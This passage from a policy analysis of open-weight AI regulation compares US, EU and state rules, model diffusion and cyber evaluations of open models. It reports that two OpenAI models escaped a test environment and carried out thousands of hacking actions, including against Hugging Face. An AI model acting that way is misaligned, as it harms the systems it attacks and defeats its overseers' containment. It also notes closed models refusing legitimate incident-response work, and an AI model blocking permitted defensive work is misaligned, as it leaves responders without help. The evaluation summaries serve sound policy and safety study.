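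The exemption helps only developers whose models the framework would cover if the weights stayed closed. Ramkumar's sources expected those developers to be OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought the framework might not cover Meta and SpaceX. A start-up with an ordinary model gains nothing from the exemption, because the government would not ask to test the model whether it was open or closed.

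The table adds a start-up whose model reaches the threshold. Like the smaller developer in the export example, it would earn €30 million from selling access and lose €20 million by publishing instead. A 30-day delay would cost it €1.8 million in sales, plus €3 million if its staff and computers cost €100,000 a day. The chip maker sells no access to its model, but expects a free model to bring in €100 million from extra chip sales over 500 days, less €25 million in release costs and liability.

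| Company | Result of publishing instead of staying closed, without relief | Cost of a 30-day review | Decision with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | +€75 million | €6 million | Publishes, as it would have anyway |
| Closed laboratory | −€465 million | €30 million | Stays closed |
| Start-up with an ordinary model | −€20 million | None | Stays closed |
| Start-up with a leading model | −€20 million | €4.8 million | Stays closed, unless it would lose customers for good |

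The last case is the closest. If a rival launched during the review and permanently took 60% of the start-up's customers, the delay would cost the start-up more than €21 million, and publishing would be slightly better. A company with one product and no established customers could plausibly lose that much. But few start-ups can afford to train a model with leading cyber capabilities.

Qiu and colleagues recommended penalties that rise with a model's performance. The American exemption has a similar effect without measuring performance, because companies with more sales lose more money from a month's delay. The EU's exemption, by contrast, does not cover models with systemic risk.

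### Publishing weights and still charging

Without a monetisation condition, a developer could publish its weights, sell hosting and support, and charge large cloud companies that host the model. The EU's guidelines allow optional hosting and support but not a separate paid licence for large users. An American start-up that charged large hosts, as Moonshot does, could therefore keep the American exemption but lose the European one.

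The press reports do not explain how the framework defines an open model. A developer whose licence caps the number of users or bans commercial use would have to ask officials whether its model qualified.

Every model's weights are private before release, so officials can exempt a model from prerelease testing only by trusting the developer's promise to publish them. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it posted the weights. An American company could announce an open model, launch a paid service without a review, and then keep postponing the release of the weights. That would be regulatory arbitrage, since the company would avoid testing by changing only its announcement. The framework may include a rule against this, such as a deadline for posting the weights, but none has been reported.

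### The reaction to Kimi K3

The White House developed the framework during a political argument over Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Officials had already considered other measures, including cutting off access through a trade blacklist and making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

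In late July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. They argued that open weights strengthen competition, give customers more control and help defenders. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

Most of the best-known signatories sell a complement to free models, such as Nvidia's chips or Microsoft's and Google's cloud computing. Nvidia was also building a 70-partner alliance around open models that month, according to SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release*. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the White House presented the framework. The meeting shows that Nvidia had access, but not that it brought about the exemption.

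OpenAI's signature is harder to explain as a business decision, since most of its income comes from closed models. That same week, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as opposing open models. But OpenAI does publish the gpt-oss models, and signing a letter against restrictions committed it to very little.

### Amodei's call for testing both kinds of model

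Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He preferred tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation.

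Amodei also called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. His proposal goes well beyond the White House framework, which is voluntary and focuses on cyber capabilities. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

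Anthropic has a commercial interest in this proposal. It earns its money from closed models, and under the August framework it faces a review that a company releasing the weights of an equally capable model does not. Mandatory tests for both kinds of model would remove that disadvantage and delay Anthropic's strongest open competitors. Sacks and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that keep smaller rivals out. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

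The charge of regulatory capture applies better to a broad testing requirement than to the one Amodei described. If the threshold were high enough, most open developers would never face a test. The few who did would be those whose models competed directly with Anthropic's, so it would matter a lot who set the threshold and how often they revised it.

Other replies were more mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* called Anthropic's statement ambiguous. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. It recommended regulating capability and risk instead of openness alone, which is close to Amodei's proposal.

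### Whether testing an open model is worth the delay

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, makes the fullest case for the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). A company that sells hosted access controls the model, its safeguards and the computers it runs on, so the government can test what customers will use. Once weights are public, people can retrain the model, connect it to other tools and pass on thousands of variants. Oktenli argues that a government test of the original could be out of date within days while still giving users false confidence.

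He adds that large companies can absorb months of compliance costs that small American developers cannot. Open weights also let independent researchers inspect a model and reproduce each other's findings. A power company can run an open-weight model on its own computers instead of sending sensitive data to a supplier.

The argument about altered copies applies mainly to good test results. If testers find that a model can break into well-defended networks, its copies probably can too, so a bad result stays useful after the weights are published. A good result is less reliable because users may remove safeguards or add skills, but testers can reduce this problem by making such changes themselves before they judge the model.

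The main argument against the exemption is that a developer can't take back published weights. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that being downloadable doesn't make a model less risky, and that the exemption will be harder to defend if open models approach the cyber capabilities of closed ones.

Suppose a dangerous flaw that a test could have caught causes €2 million of harm a day. If the developer of a hosted model finds and fixes it after 30 days, the harm totals €60 million. If the model is downloadable and attackers keep using it for two years, the harm totals €1.46 billion. Catching the flaw before release is worth about 24 times as much for the open model. Even if defenders using the same weights prevented three quarters of the harm, catching the flaw before release would still be worth about six times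 as much.

This argument holds only for models that can do serious damage, and in August officials may have thought that no American open model could. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. The known incidents that summer involved closed models. For example, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and carried out 17,600 hacking actions, according to a Hugging Face analysis that Mitchell cites.

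If open models are exempt because they are weaker, the exemption should end when they catch up. Xinhua reports that exempt models might face review after a breakthrough in capability. But if officials learn of the breakthrough from a published model, the review will come too late for that model. Officials would have to test leading open models before release to know when the exemption should end.

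American developers might also publish less if tests applied to them and not to their Chinese competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser who co-wrote *Red Teaming AI Policy*, told Axios that the existing exemption could already help Chinese open-source companies. Testing only American open models would probably help them more. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks because it faces the same danger.

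## State laws that set thresholds by size instead of openness

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws that base a developer's duties on how much computing power it used for training and how much revenue it has. Publishing a model's weights does not reduce those duties. All three laws follow a failed 2024 California bill that many people in open-source AI opposed because they thought it would end the release of powerful open models.

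### The fight over SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have had to be able to shut the model down.

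Both duties are much harder to meet for a model that anyone can download. Critics read early drafts as requiring a developer to be able to switch off every copy, including those on other people's computers. The drafts were also unclear about when a modified copy became somebody else's responsibility. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to shut down.

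By then, lawmakers had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. They had also shifted responsibility for a modified copy to anyone who spent more than $10 million on the extra training. The $10 million threshold limited how much this second change helped developers, because removing a model's safeguards costs far less. If someone spent $200,000 on turning a published model into a hacking tool, the original developer would still have had to show that it took reasonable care to prevent this.

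In the decision rule *B + R > S + K + L*, the bill would have raised *L*, the expected liability for what others do with the model, mostly for developers who publish. Suppose it raised the frontier developer's expected liability from €20 million to €60 million. With €60 million in indirect gains and €5 million in release costs, the developer would lose €5 million by publishing even an old model with no sales left to protect. Wiener's side replied that developers could already be sued for negligence, so the bill added less liability than its critics feared.

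Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly for a different reason. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Wiener then introduced SB 53, which he based on the recommendations of a state working group (MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for modified copies, but like SB 1047, it applies only to very large models.

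### What the three laws require

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's ceiling for its open-source exemption. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds.

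Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A large developer must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, follow that framework, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a model.

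| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of large developers | No | No | Every year |
| Large developers must register and share the state's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

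The New York column follows the amending bill published by the New York State Senate. Some Illinois details come from the engrossed bill, which predates the version the governor signed (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because leading developers will operate in all three states.

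None of these texts exempts open weights or adds duties for them. They define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers downloads as well as API access. SB 53 does address openness in two minor provisions. Large developers must explain how they secure their *unreleased* weights, and California's Department of Technology must consider the open-source community's views in its annual recommendations on changing the thresholds.

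A California legislative committee first set the revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. New York's law originally used a threshold based on training cost instead, covering models that took more than $100 million in computing to train (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)).

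### Three invented developers

Suppose a social media company and a small start-up each publish the weights of a very capable model, while a large laboratory sells access to one and keeps the weights private.

| | Large firm that publishes | Small firm that publishes | Large closed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Revenue last year | $40 billion | $80 million | $5 billion |
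| Short transparency report, incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework and risk summaries | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaking these rules | Yes | No | Yes |

The two large companies have the same duties, and each would still have them if it reversed its decision about releasing its weights. If compliance costs the frontier developer in the earlier examples €5 million either way, its profit falls from €500 million to €495 million if it stays closed and from €35 million to €30 million if it publishes. Publishing would still leave it €465 million worse off, because *R*, the value of the relief, is zero.

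In practice, the duties may not be equally burdensome for open and closed developers. A closed laboratory that finds New York's rules too demanding can stop serving customers there, but a developer that has published its weights cannot avoid the rules this way. The RAISE Act applies to models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, and anyone there can run a copy they downloaded earlier. However, a developer that publishes weights sees little of what people do with its model, so it will discover fewer incidents, and the reporting deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or learns enough to believe that one has happened.

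It is also unclear whether a developer must report an incident involving a copy of its model that someone else has modified. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that reports about such copies could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, which implies that she expected developers to file them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The amending bill omits that statement, but it does let a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which would be most useful to a company whose weights are public.

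All three laws are weakest on small firms. A small firm's transparency report must give the firm's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. It doesn't have to say whether anyone tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and the state cannot fine the firm for failing to publish the report. Yet nobody can recall the model once the firm has published its weights. According to SB 53's own findings, models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and more legislation may then be needed.

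"Small" here refers only to revenue. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars from investors could pay for that and still count as small if it had little revenue.

### How developers could stay below the thresholds

A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could avoid all of these duties by cutting the run by 5%, if it has no other model above the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations so far, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so models that fall below a fixed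 threshold will become more capable each year.

Developers can also stay below the threshold by building on published weights. Suppose one laboratory trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and publishes it, and an unrelated laboratory trains it further with 0.5 × 10^26. The finished model took 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used more than the threshold amount, and neither laboratory has. On the most natural reading, nobody has any duties for the finished model. SB 1047's $10 million rule would not have closed this gap, because it covered only modified copies of models that were already above the bill's thresholds.

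The revenue threshold creates a weaker incentive. Suppose a large developer's extra duties cost $3 million a year, and a growing company keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. The company would need $15 million in revenue above the $500 million threshold to cover that cost. Only a company expecting revenue between $500 million and $515 million would gain by limiting its sales, and most AI companies near that size are growing too fast for this to be worthwhile.

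A large company can't avoid the laws' duties by publishing through a subsidiary, because the laws count the revenue of every company under common control. Nor can it avoid them by handing a finished model to an independent foundation, because the duties belong to whoever trained the model. But the laws do not define control. A cloud company could take a 30% stake in a separate laboratory, supply it with chips, and profit from hosting the models the laboratory gives away. If the stake did not amount to control, the laboratory would count as small. This would be regulatory arbitrage if the cloud company would otherwise have trained the same model itself.

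The revenue threshold also works a little like a monetisation condition. A start-up that would earn $600 million by selling access to its model, but only $200 million from hosting and support if it published the weights, could avoid the large-developer duties by publishing. But it would not give up $400 million in revenue to save $3 million. The more important difference from the EU AI Act is who benefits. Read literally, the Act's recital exempts an advertising company that gives a model away, but not a start-up that lives on support contracts. The state laws do the opposite because they count the advertising revenue.

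These laws are a crude version of the graduated penalties that Qiu and colleagues recommended, with two steps instead of a sliding scale. Unlike those penalties, the laws do not reward openness.

### An exemption that depends only on the licence

California took a different approach to open source in its Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which is not about AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) explains that, from 2027, parents can set up a child's phone or computer to tell apps the child's age bracket. Companies that provide operating systems must build this feature, which is fairly easy for Apple and Microsoft, but many versions of Linux are made by volunteers and have no central user accounts. According to Slater, open-source groups warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in California.

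AB 1856, an amending bill, excludes from the definition of "operating system provider" anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. The digital rights group EFF dropped its opposition after this change and the removal of a plan to extend the age rules to browsers. Colorado adopted a similar exemption.

The exemption has no monetisation condition or size threshold, so a company that sells support for Linux qualifies as easily as a volunteer. It was also unlikely to change anyone's licence, because Linux distributors already used free licences and their alternative to the exemption was to leave California or ignore the law.

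The wording may exempt more than lawmakers intended. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it exempts the *entity* that distributes a qualifying system or application, so Microsoft and Google might try to use it for Windows and Android. Microsoft could cite the Windows calculator, which it published under the MIT licence in 2019. A court would probably not accept that a calculator exempts Windows, but the bill's text does not clearly rule out that reading.

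Exempting any company that distributes a model under a free licence would be a serious mistake in an AI law. A developer could qualify by releasing one old model, and OpenAI could claim that publishing gpt-oss exempted its closed flagship models too. The EU AI Act avoids this by exempting individual models, not their developers.

### Should duties follow knowledge and control?

Slater uses the age law to argue that legislators too often assume a single company makes a product, distributes it and can control what happens afterwards. He argues that duties should match what each actor knows and controls. This principle would spare developers from monitoring what others do with their work, though it would not exempt open source in general. He also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety depends on how and where people use a model as well as on the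 model itself.

The exemption in AB 1856 fits this principle poorly because it depends on neither knowledge nor control. It covers a company that sells Linux laptops with its own account system, which could add an age signal, but not a hobbyist who gives away an operating system without accounts under a licence that forbids changes. The bill fits the principle better where it clarifies that the duties apply to finished operating systems and consumer applications, so someone who only contributes a component is not responsible for the whole product.

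SB 53 also fits Slater's principle fairly well, even though it never mentions open models. It requires developers to explain what they did before release, which is under their control, and to report incidents they have discovered, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to prevent harm from copies they might never see.

Others think the release decision itself needs stricter rules. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, argued in Tech Policy Press in 2023 that open models should get no exemptions. He calls them "unsecured" because users can strip out their safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no common standard among developers or governments for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer moves to a more open tier only after a rigorous risk assessment shows that doing so is safe.

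The main difficulty with tying duties to control is that developers choose how much control to keep. Suppose a law required developers to monitor misuse wherever they could, and this cost a closed laboratory $10 million a year. If the laboratory published its weights, it would lose the ability to monitor misuse, and the duty would no longer apply. The law would then have the same effect as an explicit open-source exemption worth $10 million a year to the laboratory.

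Slater could reply that every developer has full control of its model until it publishes the weights, so the law can require testing before then. Such a requirement would remove much of the problem, but none of the three state laws imposes one on developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

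## How published weights spread and what that does to safety

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people copy the files to other sites, compress them to run on cheaper computers, train them further and build them into products. The developer can't see or stop most of this. An open-source exemption can therefore affect safety by adding to the supply of open models and by reducing what anyone has to disclose about them.

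### Downloads and derivatives

In August 2026 Alibaba said its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads of Google's models that year and 227 million of Meta's. A spring report by Hugging Face (2026) found that Chinese models made up 41% of the site's downloads over the previous year. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 major open models and finds that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since widened their lead.

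Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because an automated system may download the same file every time it starts. They are an even worse measure of danger, because most downloads are of small models, which are far weaker than the ones that worry governments. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and that no model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded.

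People also publish modified versions of models, called derivatives. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face figures that count 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as of Llama. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, perhaps because it includes other sites. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared on Hugging Face each day in the first seven months of 2026, so more than a quarter of those counted there are less than a year old. Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to run or retrain, is another large source of derivatives.

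### Chinese models in American products

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and it uses Qwen to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Slashdot reported that Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi.

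Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. The committees acknowledged that running the models on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

The committees worry most about dependence. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. But such a company depends mainly on the next release, as Sharma argues whole countries do.

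The House Homeland Security Committee points out that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing its origin. A company that buys the product, or a regulator investigating a fault in it, may then not know whose model it contains.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. In May, the group had found an average lag of four months on its general capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

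Government testers got similar results with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. It found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

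*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much larger lag on private tests than on public ones.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
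| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train on public test questions, whether or not they mean to. CAISI's scores fit this explanation. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42% and 78%. The public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

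Open models can also be much cheaper to use, which benefits attackers as much as anyone else. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Who is responsible for a modified model in the EU

An exempt developer does not have to document its model for downstream developers, so a company that builds on the model has to work out the model's limits from whatever the developer chose to publish.

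Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train. Anyone who modifies it would have to use more than 2 × 10^24 operations to become a provider. Three other companies work on the model in turn.

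| Company | What it does | Training operations | Duties for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Publishes the original under Apache 2.0 | 6 × 10^24 | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Security firm | Trains it to find software flaws | 1.5 × 10^24 | None |
| Software company | Trains that version to work unattended for hours | 1.2 × 10^24 | None |
| App maker | Puts the result in a chat app | None | None, though it must tell users they are talking to an AI |

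The security firm and the software company have together added 45% to the computing power used to train the original model, but neither has added as much as a third on its own. The total is 8.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold for systemic-risk duties. Unless the Commission designates the model anyway, nobody has to document the finished version or test whether it can break into networks.

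The exemption explains only part of the missing information. If the laboratory had charged for its model, it would have had to document the original, but not the other companies' changes. Information about those changes is missing because of the one-third rule.

If the security firm had used 2.5 × 10^24 operations, it would have become a provider, though Recital 109 of the AI Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification. It could then have claimed the exemption from the documentation duties itself by publishing its version under a free licence.

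The two rules also interact oddly, because an exempt developer doesn't have to disclose how much computing power it used. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure for a model like this one, it should use a third of 10^23 operations instead under the guidelines. The security firm would be far above that level, so missing documentation could give it more duties, and it has a good reason to make an estimate.

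Computing power is a crude measure of how much a modification matters. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100 chip, a third of the laboratory's training run would cost about $2.8 million, but removing an open model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Further training can also add dangerous skills. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and all its gains came from later training, yet it scores more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software flaws. An outside company that made the same gains with less than a third of the original computing power would normally have no duties as a provider.

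People publish about 200 Qwen derivatives a day, most of them probably harmless. A much lower threshold would require hobbyists to write a provider's documentation, which few of them could do. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, suggests regulating specific dangerous capabilities that appear in tests, such as reliably producing working attacks on critical software. Whether a modification was regulated would then depend on its danger rather than its cost. But someone would have to run the tests, and the person who modified the model may be anonymous.

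De Gregorio would also put duties such as watermarking on the companies that build applications, because the original developer can't enforce them once the weights are public.

### Tests of what open models can do for attackers

CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, while it was available only as a hosted service. They published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. The assessment shows that governments can test an open model before its weights are released if the developer offers a hosted service first, although neither agency had the power to stop this release.

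The testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models at the time. It completed the attack once, while two closed models had completed it six and seven times out of ten. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

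One success in ten suggests that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself if someone gave it initial access. It does not show that the model could break into a bank, because the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with its safeguards in place. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten technical tasks that involved building an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, so these results show the least a determined person could get from the model.

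Developers can test what a model could do without its safeguards by removing them before release. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss in 2025, retraining it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

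This is the right kind of test for a release that nobody can undo, but it measures only what the testers could get out of the model with their methods. Even a model's developer can underestimate what further training will produce. Z.ai, which built GLM-5.3, wrote that the model's cyber capability grew faster than expected during later training. An outsider with better training methods in 2027 might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did in 2025.

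Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI reported that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies that publish fixes days before shipping them may have to change that practice.

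There is less evidence about actual attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial firms in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breach was serious, but it doesn't show whether the attacker needed an open model to succeed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that open weights bring large research and commercial benefits, especially to people with few resources, but make misuse harder to prevent and trace. The later evidence supports both findings and makes hacking a more pressing concern.

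### What defenders and researchers gain

OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with leading closed models through their APIs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that those models refused requests containing real attack commands, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the material as an attack. The staff therefore needed an open model, and they finished the investigation with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies.

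Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it had reason to publicise this. The problem also has solutions that don't require anyone to publish weights. A closed developer could verify incident responders in advance and give them a less restricted version, or a company could keep an approved model on its own servers.

In independent tests, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Cisco has published its own open models for finding flaws in code.

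People disagree about whether open weights help attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, which often run old software they can't easily replace. Delangue's argument works better for widely shared software, where one person can find a flaw and everyone can install the fix.

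Open weights also make independent testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without using Z.ai's service. AISI uses open weights for some of its research on model transparency. Outsiders can study a closed model this closely only if its developer gives them access.

### Whom withholding delays

If a developer withholds its weights, people may still get a similar capability from a rival's published model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* builds this into a welfare model, which calculates the total benefits and harms of a release to society. It divides users into skilled attackers (such as state agencies and organised criminals), casual attackers who use whatever is free, and defenders.

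If the developer withholds its model, skilled attackers and defenders look for substitutes. They might build their own model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for another company's release, and attackers might also steal the weights. The welfare model gives each group a rate λ at which it finds a substitute, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Withholding gives skilled attackers a head start over defenders exactly when

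**λ_S > λ_D**

where *S* stands for skilled attackers and *D* for defenders.

Publishing immediately gives everyone the capability, but it adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute anyway. If the model is worth *q* to a group, the expected gain to that group after *t* years is

**q × e^(−λt)**

In the paper's baseline case, skilled attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing adds 0.39 units of capability for skilled attackers after one year and 0.50 for defenders. But a casual attacker who would never have found a substitute gains the full unit. With rates of 0.2 for skilled attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publishing adds 0.82 units for skilled attackers and 0.22 for defenders.

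A head start for attackers is therefore not enough to justify publishing. The paper also accounts for casual misuse, the help that defenders get, other benefits of openness, and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights. In a simplified version of this comparison, publishing is the better choice if skilled attackers would find a substitute quickly enough.

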